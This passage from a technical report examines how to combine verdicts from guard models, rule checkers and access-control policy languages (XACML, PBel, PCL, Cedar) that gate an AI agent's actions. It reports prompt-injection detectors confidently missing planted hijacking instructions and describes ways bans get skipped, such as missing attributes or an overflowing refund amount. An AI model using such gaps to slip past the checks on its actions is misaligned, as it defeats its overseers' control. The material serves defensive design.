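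Small samples can also create a veto by accident. If a checker denies none of 200 harmless test actions, the estimate for f is zero and the weight of its denials is infinite. A common fix is to add one imaginary denial and one imaginary permit to the counts, which gives f = 1/202 and a large but finite weight.

One can also estimate error rates without labels, from how often the checkers agree. Suppose three checkers err independently, and each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless actions. A and B agree on 74% of actions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The only accuracies above 50% that produce these figures are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same figures, so the estimate depends on assuming that the checkers are better than chance.

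The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a general method in 1979, for clinicians who had assessed the same patients when nobody knew the right answers. Applied to an agent's checkers, it works as follows:

1. Guess each action's probability of harm, for example from the share of checkers that deny it.
2. Estimate each checker's d and f as if these probabilities were correct.
3. Use the new d and f in Bayes' theorem to recalculate each action's probability of harm.
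4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Weak supervision applies the same idea to labellers that may abstain. Its users write many rough rules for labelling training data, and software such as Snorkel estimates the rules' accuracies from how often they agree on examples that more than one rule labels. This suits an agent's checkers because some of them abstain, as the credential scanner does on every spreadsheet. But if two checkers never apply to the same action, the software can't compare their verdicts to estimate the accuracy of either.

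*Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* describes a simpler approach from sensor engineering, which estimates each detector's misses and false alarms by treating the fused decision as the truth. This can become circular. If the model reviewer starts with so much weight that the fused decision always matches its verdict, the reviewer will appear to be perfect.

Learning without labels is least reliable for estimating how often checkers miss harms. When nearly all actions are harmless, nearly all agreement between checkers is about harmless actions, so the estimates of f are good and those of d are poor. Two checkers that share a blind spot also agree when they miss the same harms, and this agreement inflates their estimated accuracy.

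### Scores in access-control policies

*Policy-based access control from numerical evidence* (Crampton, Huth and Morisset) proposes Peal, a policy language that combines numerical evidence for access-control decisions that depend on risk, cost or reputation. *PEALT* (Huth and Kuo, 2014) extends the language and describes a tool that checks policies written in it.

A Peal rule assigns a score to a signal, such as "the file comes from an uncertified source", and has no effect if the signal is absent. A policy combines the scores of the signals that are present by taking their minimum, maximum, sum or product, and returns a default score if there are none. The policy writer can then combine policies by minimum or maximum and compare the result with a threshold.

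One of Huth and Kuo's examples scores trust in a software download using two policies and takes the lower result. The first policy defaults to 1 and takes the minimum of three distrust signals: 0.1 for a company device, 0.2 for an uncertified origin and 0.2 for a file whose hash (a digital fingerprint) doesn't match. The second adds up signs of trust, such as 0.2 for the operating system iOS and 0.1 for a recent patch.

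If a company allows the installation only when the final score is above 0.2, any one of the three distrust signals blocks it, whatever the signs of trust add up to. The policy is then deny-overrides. With a threshold of 0.1, only the company-device signal still blocks the installation on its own. Somebody who lowers the threshold to reduce false blocks may not realize that the other two signals no longer do.

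PEALT can find such effects. It translates the policy into constraints for Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of constraints or proves that none exist. In the download example, the author can check whether the thresholds 0.1 and 0.2 always lead to the same decision, and Z3 finds a case where they don't. PEALT can translate a policy in two ways. The first lists the smallest sets of signals that are enough to pass the threshold, but the number of these sets can grow exponentially. The second leaves the arithmetic to Z3, which keeps the translation short but can make policies with products hard to analyze.

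The log-odds rule can be written in Peal as a sum. The first translation method requires the scores in a sum to be non-negative, so permits would score zero and their weights would move into the threshold. For the email, the reviewer's denial would then add 4.18 points and the classifier's 3.35. The threshold is 3.36 if a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block, and 4.97 if it is 10 times as bad. With the threshold at 3.36, PEALT could prove that the reviewer's denial is always enough to block the email and that the classifier's alone is not.

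A score in Peal can also be a range. In a car-rental example in PEALT's *Getting started*, the trust score for an unfamiliar type of driving licence is between 0.3 and 0.5. This is useful when the author isn't sure of a number. But the analysis covers only what follows from the scores, so it can't detect that a score is wrong.

### How well calibrated guard models are

A checker's scores are calibrated if they match how often actions are harmful, so that about 70% of actions scored 0.7 are harmful. A system can convert calibrated scores into likelihood ratios without estimating anything else. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

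*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the expected calibration error of nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The models were tested on 12 datasets of user prompts and model responses. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts (14.4%), and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses (11.4%). Most models were overconfident. On one test set, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

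Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard still classified them well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The other five models tested on these prompts had ECEs between 40% and 69%. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr.

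Some scores also measure the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a blank space and had Llama Guard 3 classify it as safe or unsafe. The model's average probability of "safe" was 63% when the user's prompt was harmless and 16% when it was harmful. A system that adds this score to the score from a separate check of the prompt counts the prompt twice.

Measured error rates, which a designer could use instead of the scores, also change between datasets. On responses from one test set, WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 missed 35.6% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless ones, so a deny verdict multiplies the odds of harm by 18. On HarmBench, it missed 3.7% and wrongly flagged 35.3%, so a deny verdict multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

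Newer models are somewhat better calibrated. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which produces a log likelihood ratio directly. It hides parts of the text, measures how well it can reconstruct them assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe, and takes the difference. Its average ECE was 8.8%, versus 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

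LLaDA-Guard's probabilities are based on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is rarely true of an agent's actions. Under that assumption, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, so if 1% of actions are harmful, the actual probability of harm is 8.3%. A score calibrated on a balanced test set needs to be adjusted for the actual rate of harmful actions before anyone compares it with the cost threshold.

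### Confident misses

Attackers cause the largest errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors, including two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, the detector in Meta's LlamaFirewall. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then used the same thresholds on other kinds of input, such as emails and tables with an instruction planted in them.

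The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. But in every test with enough misses to measure, they gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless.

The overall ECE can hide this. In a test with 778 harmless documents and 60 containing planted scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an ECE of 0.06, but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall figure was low because most of the documents were harmless. The 0.91 somewhat overstates the miscalibration, since even a perfectly calibrated detector gives some attacks low scores. A better check is to count the attacks among the inputs with low scores. For planted instructions that hijack the model's task without any harmful wording, 104 attacks and about 665 harmless documents scored below 0.004. About 14% of these inputs were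 attacks, but if the scores were calibrated, less than 0.4% would have been.

In the log-odds rule, one such score can outweigh everything else. Suppose this detector replaces the classifier in the email example and returns 0.002, about its average for a missed attack. If the system treats the score as the probability of an attack when attacks and harmless inputs are equally common, the probability of harm falls to 0.02% despite the reviewer's denial. The system would then allow the email even if a missed harm were 4,000 times as bad as a false block. But based on the detector's error rates on hijacking instructions, a permit multiplies the odds of harm by only 0.81, which makes the probability of harm 8%.

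The same type of attack makes another detector, ProtectAI-v2, flag attacks less often than harmless documents. It flagged 31% of the attacks and 40% of the harmless documents, so a permit from it is weak evidence of an attack.

### Recalibration and its limits

Defenders of weighted scores can reply that miscalibration is fixable. The most common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. This doesn't change the ranking of the inputs or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

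The constant has to come from labelled examples, preferably similar to the inputs the checker will receive. For the prompts in WildGuardMix, Liu and colleagues reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9% with 100 examples from the same source, but only to 26.0% with examples from a different dataset. For Llama Guard 3's judgements of responses, examples from the other dataset worsened calibration, raising the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%.

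Two other methods need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the model a blank input and corrects for any bias in its output. This improved most models' calibration on prompts, but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. Batch calibration corrects for the average score in a batch of recent inputs, so it works poorly when the batch is unusual. On a dataset containing only harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. An agent under sustained attack would produce similar batches.

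Guard models often give different scores to paraphrases of the same text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training them to score paraphrases similarly also improved their calibration.

Another option is to train a second model to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on datasets not used in training. The models ranked verdicts well by reliability, but even the best combination had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206. Biswas found a similar pattern when using a general language model as a judge. The judge missed 80.5% of hijacking instructions at its fixed threshold, but it would rank a random attack above a random harmless document about 91% of the time. A new threshold would therefore catch many of the attacks, but choosing one requires examples of attacks.

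Conformal methods use calibration data to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies a conformal method to mathematics problems, where a model produces several solutions and the system combines their answers. A majority vote was right 82.3% of the time, and weighting each solution by a quality score raised this to 87.4%. Declining to answer the least certain problems, fewer than 5% of the total, raised accuracy on the rest to 90.1%. For an agent, declining would mean escalating the decision to a person.

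These guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar method to choose between language models, states this condition as exchangeability, meaning that old and new cases could be swapped without changing the statistics. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary requests, but an attacker who looks for inputs that the checkers misjudge violates it.

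A cruder protection is to cap the weights, so that no single checker can multiply or divide the odds by more than, say, 20. In the email example, the detector's score of 0.002 would then reduce the probability of harm to 0.5% instead of 0.02%. The cap also weakens checkers that should have a large weight, such as the credential scanner, so a designer might apply it only to permits from classifiers and model reviewers.

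Moderate errors in the weights often don't change the decision. If the reviewer's false-block rate were 4% instead of 8%, the probability of harm for the customer-list email would be 8.3% instead of 4.3%. If the rate were 16%, the probability would be 2.2%. In both cases the system would still block the email at a cost ratio of 50 and allow it at a ratio of 10.

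## Letting policy authors define the combining rule

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay an invoice only if the finance rule and the model reviewer both permit the payment. Deny-overrides is too lenient, because it also allows the payment if one permits it and the other is not applicable. Li and colleagues point out that XACML 2.0 has no combining rule for this simple policy. XACML 3.0 can express it by applying deny-unless-permit to each checker and then deny-overrides to the results, but only because OASIS added deny-unless-permit to the standard.

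XACML also allows users to define their own combining rules, but it has no language for writing them, so programmers have to code each new rule into every engine that will use it. Crampton and Williams (2017) add in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* that a company may need more and more custom rules over time, since no new rule is guaranteed to be the last one needed. The alternative is an engine that supports a language in which policy authors can write any combining rule they want.

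### Belnap's four values

In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap published a logic for reasoning with incomplete and contradictory information. Each statement is true, false, neither (there is no information about it) or both (the information is contradictory). In access control, "true" means permit, "false" means deny, "neither" means that no policy applies, and "both" means that policies conflict.

The four values have two orderings. The truth ordering ranks them by how permissive they are, with deny at the bottom and permit at the top. The knowledge ordering ranks them by how much information they contain, with "neither" at the bottom and "both" at the top. In each ordering, the other two values are in the middle and are not ranked against each other.

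Each ordering provides two operators for combining the verdicts of policies p and q:

- p ∧ q permits only if both permit, and denies if either denies.
- p ∨ q permits if either permits, and denies only if both deny.
- p ⊕ q pools the information. A permit and a "neither" give permit, and a permit and a deny give "both".
- p ⊗ q keeps only the information that p and q share. A permit and a deny give "neither".

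The company's rule for invoices is p ∧ q, if the enforcement point blocks everything except a permit.

### Deny-overrides and first-applicable in PBel

Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, use these values in a policy language called PBel (pronounced "pebble"). A basic PBel policy returns permit or deny if its condition is true and "neither" otherwise. Policy authors combine policies with Belnap's operators and with a replacement operator. For example, p[both → deny] returns deny if p returns "both", and otherwise returns p's verdict. The replacement can also be another policy.

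The three main combining rules are short in this notation:

- deny-overrides: (p ⊕ q)[both → deny]
- permit-overrides: (p ⊕ q)[both → permit]
- first-applicable: p[neither → q], which PBel abbreviates to p > q

| p | q | p ⊕ q | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Both | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Deny | Permit | Both | Deny | Permit | Deny |
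| Permit | Neither | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Neither | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

A policy author who doesn't want to settle conflicts in advance can use p ⊕ q by itself. The result for the email with the customer list would be "both", because the partner-email rule permits it and the model reviewer denies it. This result shows that the checkers disagreed, which a plain deny wouldn't. Bruns and Huth also describe a rule that passes every undecided action to a second policy, p[neither → q][both → q]. If q is a person, the automatic checkers decide the clear cases and the person decides the rest.

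Authors can mix these operators within one policy. In Baracaldo's example of the email ban, an author could use the > operator to put a permission for messages to the emergency contact in front of the email policy. The exception would override the ban without letting any other permission do so.

### When to fill gaps

Turning "neither" into deny before merging verdicts can change the result. Bruns and Huth give the example of a city that wants to merge the policies of its two libraries. One library lets the public use its coatroom. The other has no coatroom, so its policy returns "neither" for such a request. Merging the two verdicts gives permit. But if each library first turns "neither" into deny as a precaution, the merged result is "both", which is a conflict. The city also resolves conflicts as deny, so it bans the public from its only coatroom.

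Suppose an agent's credential scanner doesn't apply to spreadsheets. If its software reports "not applicable" as a deny, the agent can't send spreadsheets. Unless a missing verdict is a reason to block, the system should apply a default verdict only after it has combined the verdicts from all the checkers.

### Checking a PBel policy for gaps and conflicts

PBel includes a method for finding gaps and conflicts in a policy before anyone uses it. Software derives two logical formulas from each policy. One is true when the policy returns permit or "both", and the other is true when it returns deny or "both". A policy has a gap if both formulas can be false for the same request, and a conflict if both can be true. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, either finds such a request or proves that there is none.

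Bruns and Huth applied this analysis to a university's firewall policy with six rules. The rules permit valid outgoing packets, permit certain incoming packets and block all other incoming packets. No rule covers an invalid outgoing packet, so the policy returns "neither" and the outcome depends on the default decision.

The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In another example, a file server permits reads and denies writes, and its owner asks whether treating conflicts as denials would change anything. It would change the result for a request that both reads and writes. If the owner adds the assumption that no such request exists, the solver proves that the change can't make the policy stricter.

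The analysis can also include checkers that aren't written in PBel by treating their verdicts as unknowns. This is useful for agents because a solver can't predict what a model reviewer will return. The solver can still prove, for instance, that a denial from the credential scanner blocks the action whatever the reviewer returns.

### Functional and canonical completeness

A language is functionally complete if it can express every possible decision table. With four values and two checkers, a table has 16 rows and there are about 4.3 billion different tables. PBel can express all of them, as well as every table for three or more checkers. A majority vote of three policies, for example, is

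(p₁ ∧ p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₃) ∨ (p₂ ∧ p₃).

Two permits and an abstention give "permit". A permit, a deny and an abstention give "neither". By contrast, Crampton and Williams report that XACML isn't functionally complete, even though they count 12 combining operators in it.

Even when a policy language can express a rule, the formula can be hard to find. XACML's only-one-applicable rule becomes (p ⊕ q) ⊕ ((p ⊕ ¬p) ⊗ (q ⊕ ¬q)) in PBel, where ¬ swaps permit and deny. Few people would come up with this formula or recognize the rule from it.

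Crampton and Williams therefore want a language in which software can write the formula directly from the decision table. Each row becomes a term that returns the row's result if the checkers' verdicts match that row, and "neither" if they don't. The ⊕ operator joins the terms. At most one row matches, so the formula returns that row's result. A language is canonically complete if it can build every such term by applying one-place operators, such as ¬, to single verdicts and combining the results with only ⊗ and ⊕.

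PBel is functionally complete but not canonically complete. Its only basic one-place operator is ¬, which leaves "neither" unchanged, and combining "neither" values with ⊗ or ⊕ gives "neither". A formula of the required form therefore can't deny by default when every checker is silent. PBel can still express this default in other ways, such as p[neither → deny], so the result restricts only how its formulas can be written.

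To get canonical completeness, Crampton and Williams use ⊗ with two one-place operators. One swaps "neither" and "both". The other turns "neither" into deny, deny into permit, permit into "both", and "both" into "neither". Their program, under 150 lines of Python, translates any decision table into a formula with these three operators, so policy authors only have to fill in the table.

Mistakes can be hard to spot in tables too. In one example, an administrator lists the desired result for five of the 64 possible combinations of verdicts from three policies, and the combined policy returns "neither" for the other 59. If only the third policy denies, the result is permit, but if only the first denies, no row matches and the default decision applies. The administrator might well have intended this, but a reviewer would have to notice that the row is missing.

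### An error is not a conflict

Belnap's logic has no value for a checker that crashed. Bruns and Huth suggest that "both" could represent XACML's indeterminate, although they expect that "neither" would sometimes fit better. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, object that using "both" gives wrong results. If one policy permits a request and the other returns indeterminate, XACML's permit-overrides permits the request. In PBel, ⊕ combines the permit and the "both" into "both", and the formula that Bruns and Huth label permit-overrides turns this into a deny.

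The counterexample depends partly on what seems to be a slip. The formula Bruns and Huth give under that label, (p ⊕ q)[both → deny], is deny-overrides. With the correct formula, a permit and an error give permit, as they should. But a deny and an error also give permit, even though no policy has permitted the request. XACML returns deny or indeterminate in this case, so the objection holds even after the correction.

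Ramli and colleagues explain that "both" is too strong because an error in a permit rule can hide a permit but not a deny. "Neither" is too weak because it discards the fact that the rule might have returned a permit. Crampton and Williams keep "both" for real conflicts and record an error as the set of verdicts the checker might have returned.

### PCL: one verdict at a time

A PBel formula names each policy it combines, so someone has to rewrite it whenever the company adds a checker. The majority formula also grows, from three pairs for three checkers to ten groups of three for five. The Policy Combining Language (PCL) of Li and colleagues avoids both problems because its rules apply to any number of checkers.

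A policy author can write a PCL rule as a table that combines two verdicts, each of which can be permit, deny, not applicable or indeterminate. The engine combines the first two verdicts, then combines the result with each remaining verdict in turn. This makes the rule a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states based on its input. Here the states are the four possible results so far. For the email with the customer list, the verdicts are permit, indeterminate, permit, deny and not applicable. Under deny-overrides, the automaton starts at permit, moves to indeterminate, stays there, moves to deny and stays there.

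First-applicable works the same way, but majority voting can't, because the result so far doesn't show the size of the lead. The automaton is in the same state after one permit as after two. If a deny follows, the automaton has to give the same result in both cases, although the first is a tie and the second is a majority for permit.

With more states, the automaton could count verdicts, but only up to a fixed limit. To tell whether at least two checkers permit or at least two deny, it would need to distinguish nine situations, one for each combination of zero, one, or at least two permits with zero, one, or at least two denials. No fixed number of states is enough to determine the majority among any number of checkers.

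### PCL: conditions on the counts

PCL's other kind of rule is a set of linear constraints on the number of checkers that returned each verdict. Strong majority permits an action if

#permit > #deny + #not applicable + #indeterminate.

A rule that blocks an action after two denials could deny if #deny ≥ 2, and permit if #deny ≤ 1 and #permit ≥ 1. The conditions for different results must never be true at the same time, and existing software can check this.

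Constraints don't depend on the order of the verdicts, so they can't express first-applicable. They also don't depend on which checker returned which verdict, so they can't give the credential scanner a veto that the model reviewers lack. A company could add that veto by nesting, using a constraint for a two-out-of-three vote among the reviewers and then combining the result with the scanner's verdict by deny-overrides.

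Li and colleagues built PCL into an existing XACML engine and also had to decide how to handle obligations, which are duties attached to a decision, such as logging an export. If two checkers permit an action and each attaches a duty, a policy author can use a two-verdict table to require both duties, the first one, or either. PCL accepts such a table only if every combined permit has at least one permit among the verdicts it combines, and every combined deny has at least one deny, so that duties always come from a checker that agrees with the decision. This also prevents rules in which two denials make a permit.

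### FACPL: a fixed menu with exact definitions

*A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) presents FACPL, a language that has exact definitions but doesn't let policy authors write their own combining rules. It comes with an editor, a Java library for enforcing policies and an analysis based on the solver Z3. FACPL offers eight combining rules, none of which is a majority vote. Six are from XACML, and two are from Li and colleagues: weak consensus, which requires that no checker contradicts another, and strong consensus, which requires that all checkers return the same verdict.

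Even a familiar combining rule can have an unexpected result. In one example from Margheri and colleagues, three rules permit doctors to read and write electronic prescriptions and pharmacists to read them, and the policy combines them with permit-overrides. If a pharmacist tries to write a prescription, no rule matches and the result is "not applicable", so a permit-based enforcement point would allow the request. Margheri and colleagues fix this by switching to deny-unless-permit or by adding a rule that denies everything.

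### How much Cedar can express with one rule

Unlike PBel and PCL, Cedar doesn't let policy authors define the combining rule. It always uses deny-overrides with a default of deny. *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis of Rule-Based Access Control*, by Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, shows that how much this restricts authors depends on what they can write in the conditions. The paper compares rule languages by the sets of requests that policies can permit. If conditions can't contain "not", deny-overrides with a default of deny can express fewer policies than first-applicable with the same default.

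Suppose a company wants to permit email, deny email with customer data, and permit email with customer data if a manager has approved it. A first-applicable list can do this by putting the rule for approved emails first. Under deny-overrides, the rule against emailing customer data also blocks approved emails, because they still contain customer data. The company can fix this by denying only email that contains customer data and lacks approval. Masoumzadeh and colleagues found that once conditions can contain "not", permit rules alone can express everything that first-applicable can.

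Cedar's "unless" clauses provide this "not", so there are few policies it can't express with its single combining rule. It can even take a vote among three model reviewers. If the software passes their verdicts to Cedar as facts about the request, a forbid policy can match whenever at least two of them are denials. The main drawback is still that only the owner of a ban can add an exception to it.

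### Reviewing and testing a custom rule

In return, Cedar policies are easier to review, because a forbid policy blocks every request it matches, whatever the other policies contain. In PBel, the effect of a policy depends on the operators around it. For example, the implication operator, p ⊃ q, permits an action whenever p denies it, so a new denial inside p can allow an action that was blocked before. Bruns and Huth include this operator mainly for completeness and don't expect policy authors to use it much. PCL can express a rule that permits an action if an odd number of checkers permit it, so a second approval cancels the first.

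Custom combining rules hinder automated analysis less than they hinder human review. Checking a PBel policy is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every policy. But the conditions alone can make checking this hard, so a language with a single combining rule and complicated conditions has the same worst case. The combining rule is easy to test if there are few checkers. Five checkers with four possible verdicts each can return 1,024 combinations, and a program can test them all in a fraction of a second. It can check that every combination leads to a decision, that the scanner's denial always blocks the action, and that changing a permit to a deny never unblocks an action.

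Cedar's approach is therefore better when many teams add policies without consulting one another. A custom rule makes more sense for a small set of checkers with one owner, such as three model reviewers and a credential scanner in front of a mail tool. The owner can keep the tests with the rule and rerun them whenever someone changes the rule or adds a checker.

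## How silence, missing information and crashes are counted

When a checker breaks, a deny-overrides system can either ignore it or count it as a denial. Engineers call the first approach fail-open, because the action can still proceed, and the second fail-closed, because the failure blocks the action. Designers of current systems disagree about which is right, and some products do both in different places.

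### Trying both possibilities

Suppose the export rule fails on the email with the customer list because the decision point can't find the approval field. The rule can only deny, so if the field had been there, it would have returned either deny or "not applicable". Li and colleagues propose combining each of these two verdicts in turn with the verdicts of the other checkers. If both combinations give the same result, the error made no difference and that result stands. If they differ, the combined result is indeterminate. For a permit rule that fails, the two possible verdicts are permit and "not applicable".

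Under deny-overrides, with one broken rule and one working checker, this gives:

| Broken rule | Working checker | If the broken rule applies | If it doesn't apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit rule | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Permit rule | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit rule | Not applicable | Permit | Not applicable | Undecided |
| Deny rule | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
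| Deny rule | Permit | Deny | Permit | Undecided |
| Deny rule | Not applicable | Deny | Not applicable | Undecided |

A default of deny also settles the last row, because the action is blocked whatever the missing verdict would have been. Only two rows then depend on that verdict.

A model reviewer that times out leaves more uncertainty than a broken rule, because the reviewer could have returned either a permit or a deny. Under deny-overrides, the missing verdict could change the outcome unless another checker denies the action.

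Each failed checker doubles the number of possible verdict combinations. But if a stricter verdict never unblocks an action under the combining rule, testing two combinations is enough to tell whether the missing verdicts could change the result. In one, every failed checker returns the strictest verdict it could have given, and in the other, the most lenient.

Li and colleagues inferred this principle from XACML 2.0, which handled errors in permit rules and deny rules differently without explaining why. The standard didn't apply the principle everywhere. Under its first-applicable algorithm, if a permit rule has an error and the next rule permits the request, the result is indeterminate, even though the request would be permitted whether or not the broken rule applied. Li and colleagues would return a permit here. They make an exception when combining whole policies rather than rules, because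 two policies may attach different duties to the permit.

### A denial without a deny rule

XACML 2.0 could even deny a request that no deny rule covered. In an example from Li and colleagues, deny-overrides combines two policies. The first contains a deny rule that doesn't apply to the request and a permit rule that fails. The second policy permits the request. XACML 2.0 evaluates this as follows:

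1. In the first policy, "not applicable" and the failed permit rule combine to indeterminate.
2. The standard's version of deny-overrides for whole policies counts every indeterminate result as a deny.
3. The first policy therefore counts as a deny, which overrides the second policy's permit.

The request should go through because the second policy permits it whether or not the broken rule applies. But step 1 discards the fact that the broken rule could only have permitted the request, never denied it.

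XACML 2.0's permit-overrides did not behave this way, so the two rules weren't symmetric. Li and colleagues proposed ranking indeterminate between deny and permit, and doubted that any policy author relied on the old behaviour. That change alone would make the result in the example indeterminate. To return a permit, the engine has to record which verdicts were possible. Their language, PCL, does this by letting a policy return a set of possible outcomes, such as {permit, not applicable}, instead of a single one.

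### Three kinds of indeterminate in XACML 3.0

XACML 3.0 adopted a simpler version of this idea. It has three kinds of indeterminate result:

- Indeterminate{P}: without the error, the result could have been a permit but not a deny.
- Indeterminate{D}: it could have been a deny but not a permit.
- Indeterminate{DP}: it could have been either.

Deny-overrides then works through these steps and stops at the first that fits:

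1. If any result is a deny, return deny.
2. If any result is Indeterminate{DP}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If any result is Indeterminate{D} and another is a permit or Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If any result is Indeterminate{D}, return Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any result is a permit, return permit.
6. If any result is Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, return "not applicable".

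In the example from Li and colleagues, the first policy now returns Indeterminate{P} and the second returns a permit, so the evaluation reaches step 5 and permits the request. The ACAL draft behind XACML 4.0 keeps this approach.

The decision point's response has only the four basic outcomes, so the enforcement point receives all three kinds as plain "indeterminate". The decision then depends only on whether the enforcement point is deny-based or permit-based, not on whether the failed rule was a ban or a permission.

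Both types also treat "indeterminate" and "not applicable" alike. This is awkward if a coding agent's owner wants to allow commands that no rule mentions but block a command when a ban can't be evaluated. The owner can do this by adding a rule that permits everything and using a deny-based enforcement point. If no other rule applies, the extra rule permits the command. If a ban can't be evaluated, step 3 returns Indeterminate{DP} and the enforcement point blocks the command. If a permit rule can't be evaluated, the extra rule permits the command at step 5.

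XACML also lets the policy author specify, for each attribute, whether its absence is an error. If it isn't, the decision point treats a missing attribute as an empty list of values. A ban that looks for a particular value in that list doesn't match, and nothing in the result shows that information was missing.

### Cedar skips a policy that fails

Cedar has no indeterminate outcome. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the engine keeps only the policies whose conditions are true and applies deny-overrides to those. A policy that produces an error doesn't count as true, so the engine drops it and lists the error in the diagnostics that accompany the decision. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) gives the example of a policy that refers to "resource.pwner" when the resource has no such attribute.

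If an error causes a permit policy to be skipped, its permission disappears and the default of deny may block the request, so skipping is fail-closed. Skipping a forbid policy is fail-open, because the ban disappears and a request it would have blocked may go through. Cedar's proof that forbid wins still holds, because it covers only forbid policies that evaluate to true.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in policy writing, gives an example with two policies. One lets anyone connect to any endpoint, and the other forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless the field "viaAdminNetwork" is true. The application sets this field to true for calls from the administrators' network and leaves it out for all others. When a call comes from outside that network, the forbid policy fails because the field is missing, Cedar skips it, and the permit policy allows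 the connection that the forbid policy was meant to block.

The same post has an example of a permission that fails. A policy permits logins from the primary site, or by an emergency account from anywhere, but its author misspelled the attribute that identifies the emergency account. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "or" if the first half is true, so ordinary logins work and nobody notices the error. In an emergency away from the primary site, Cedar evaluates the misspelled half, the policy fails, and the account can't log in.

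### The reasons for skipping

Cedar's security guide states the rule, which it calls skip-on-error, without giving a reason. AWS's account of the language's design explains default deny, forbid wins and the lack of ordering, but doesn't discuss errors. A comment in Cedar's source code says that the developers debated other ways of handling errors and left room to add them, but that skipping is currently the only option.

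The best argument for skipping is probably that it keeps the application available. Many people can add policies to one Cedar system, and a forbid policy may cover every request. If any error blocked the request, one misspelled attribute in such a policy could stop the whole application. Skipping limits the damage to the broken policy. This argument is convincing for permissions, where the worst result of skipping is a false block, but weaker for prohibitions, because the application keeps running without a protection that somebody thought necessary.

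An application can reverse Cedar's choice. One Cloud Please suggests overriding an "allow" whenever the diagnostics contain an error. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, lists evaluation errors among the failures that always block the tool call. The framework also blocks all tool calls if it can't establish the user's identity. If the developer's own code for looking up the user or adding facts crashes, the framework raises the error by default, but the developer can set it to deny the call or let it proceed instead.

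Cerbos, another authorization vendor, has added a strict mode that makes its engine treat errors in policy conditions as denials. Without strict mode, the engine silently skips them.

### How far schema validation helps

Cedar protects against skipped bans mainly by finding the errors before anyone uses the policy. The developer writes a schema listing the types of users, resources and actions and the attributes each can have, and a validator checks each policy against it. If the schema marks "viaAdminNetwork" as optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. The author then has to write that the ban applies unless the field exists and is true, so the ban still works when the field is missing.

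Cutler and colleagues proved that the validator is sound. A policy that passes won't cause a type error or refer to an unknown attribute, provided that the request and its data match the schema. Cedar's guide to validation lists what can still go wrong:

- Arithmetic can overflow when a number no longer fits into 64 bits.
- The policy may refer to a user or resource that is missing from the data supplied with the request.
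- Outside the validator's default strict mode, a policy may try to convert a malformed string into an IP address or a decimal number.

An attacker could exploit the first of these. Suppose a policy forbids a refund if the amount plus the customer's earlier refunds exceeds $500. If the agent proposes the largest 64-bit number as the amount, the addition overflows and Cedar skips the policy. A payment system would presumably reject such a refund, but Cedar might not stop it.

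The request data must also match the schema, which Cedar doesn't check unless the application uses the tools for doing so. The guide describes a valid policy that permits access if an employee's name is "superuser" or their job level is above 8. The policy fails on a record that has a "firstName" but no "name", and would also fail on a job level stored as the word "admin". A schema change can also make old policies fail, so the guide recommends reviewing them after every change.

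Schemas are easier to produce for agents, because an agent's tools already come with machine-readable descriptions. AWS uses a language model to turn plain-language rules into Cedar policies for AgentCore, and validates the results against a schema generated from those descriptions. Strands Agents can build a schema the same way, and then rejects a policy that misspells "delete_record" before the agent starts. But tool descriptions cover only the arguments of a call, so an approval that the application looks up in a database needs its own entry in the schema.

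### Microsoft's conflicting clauses

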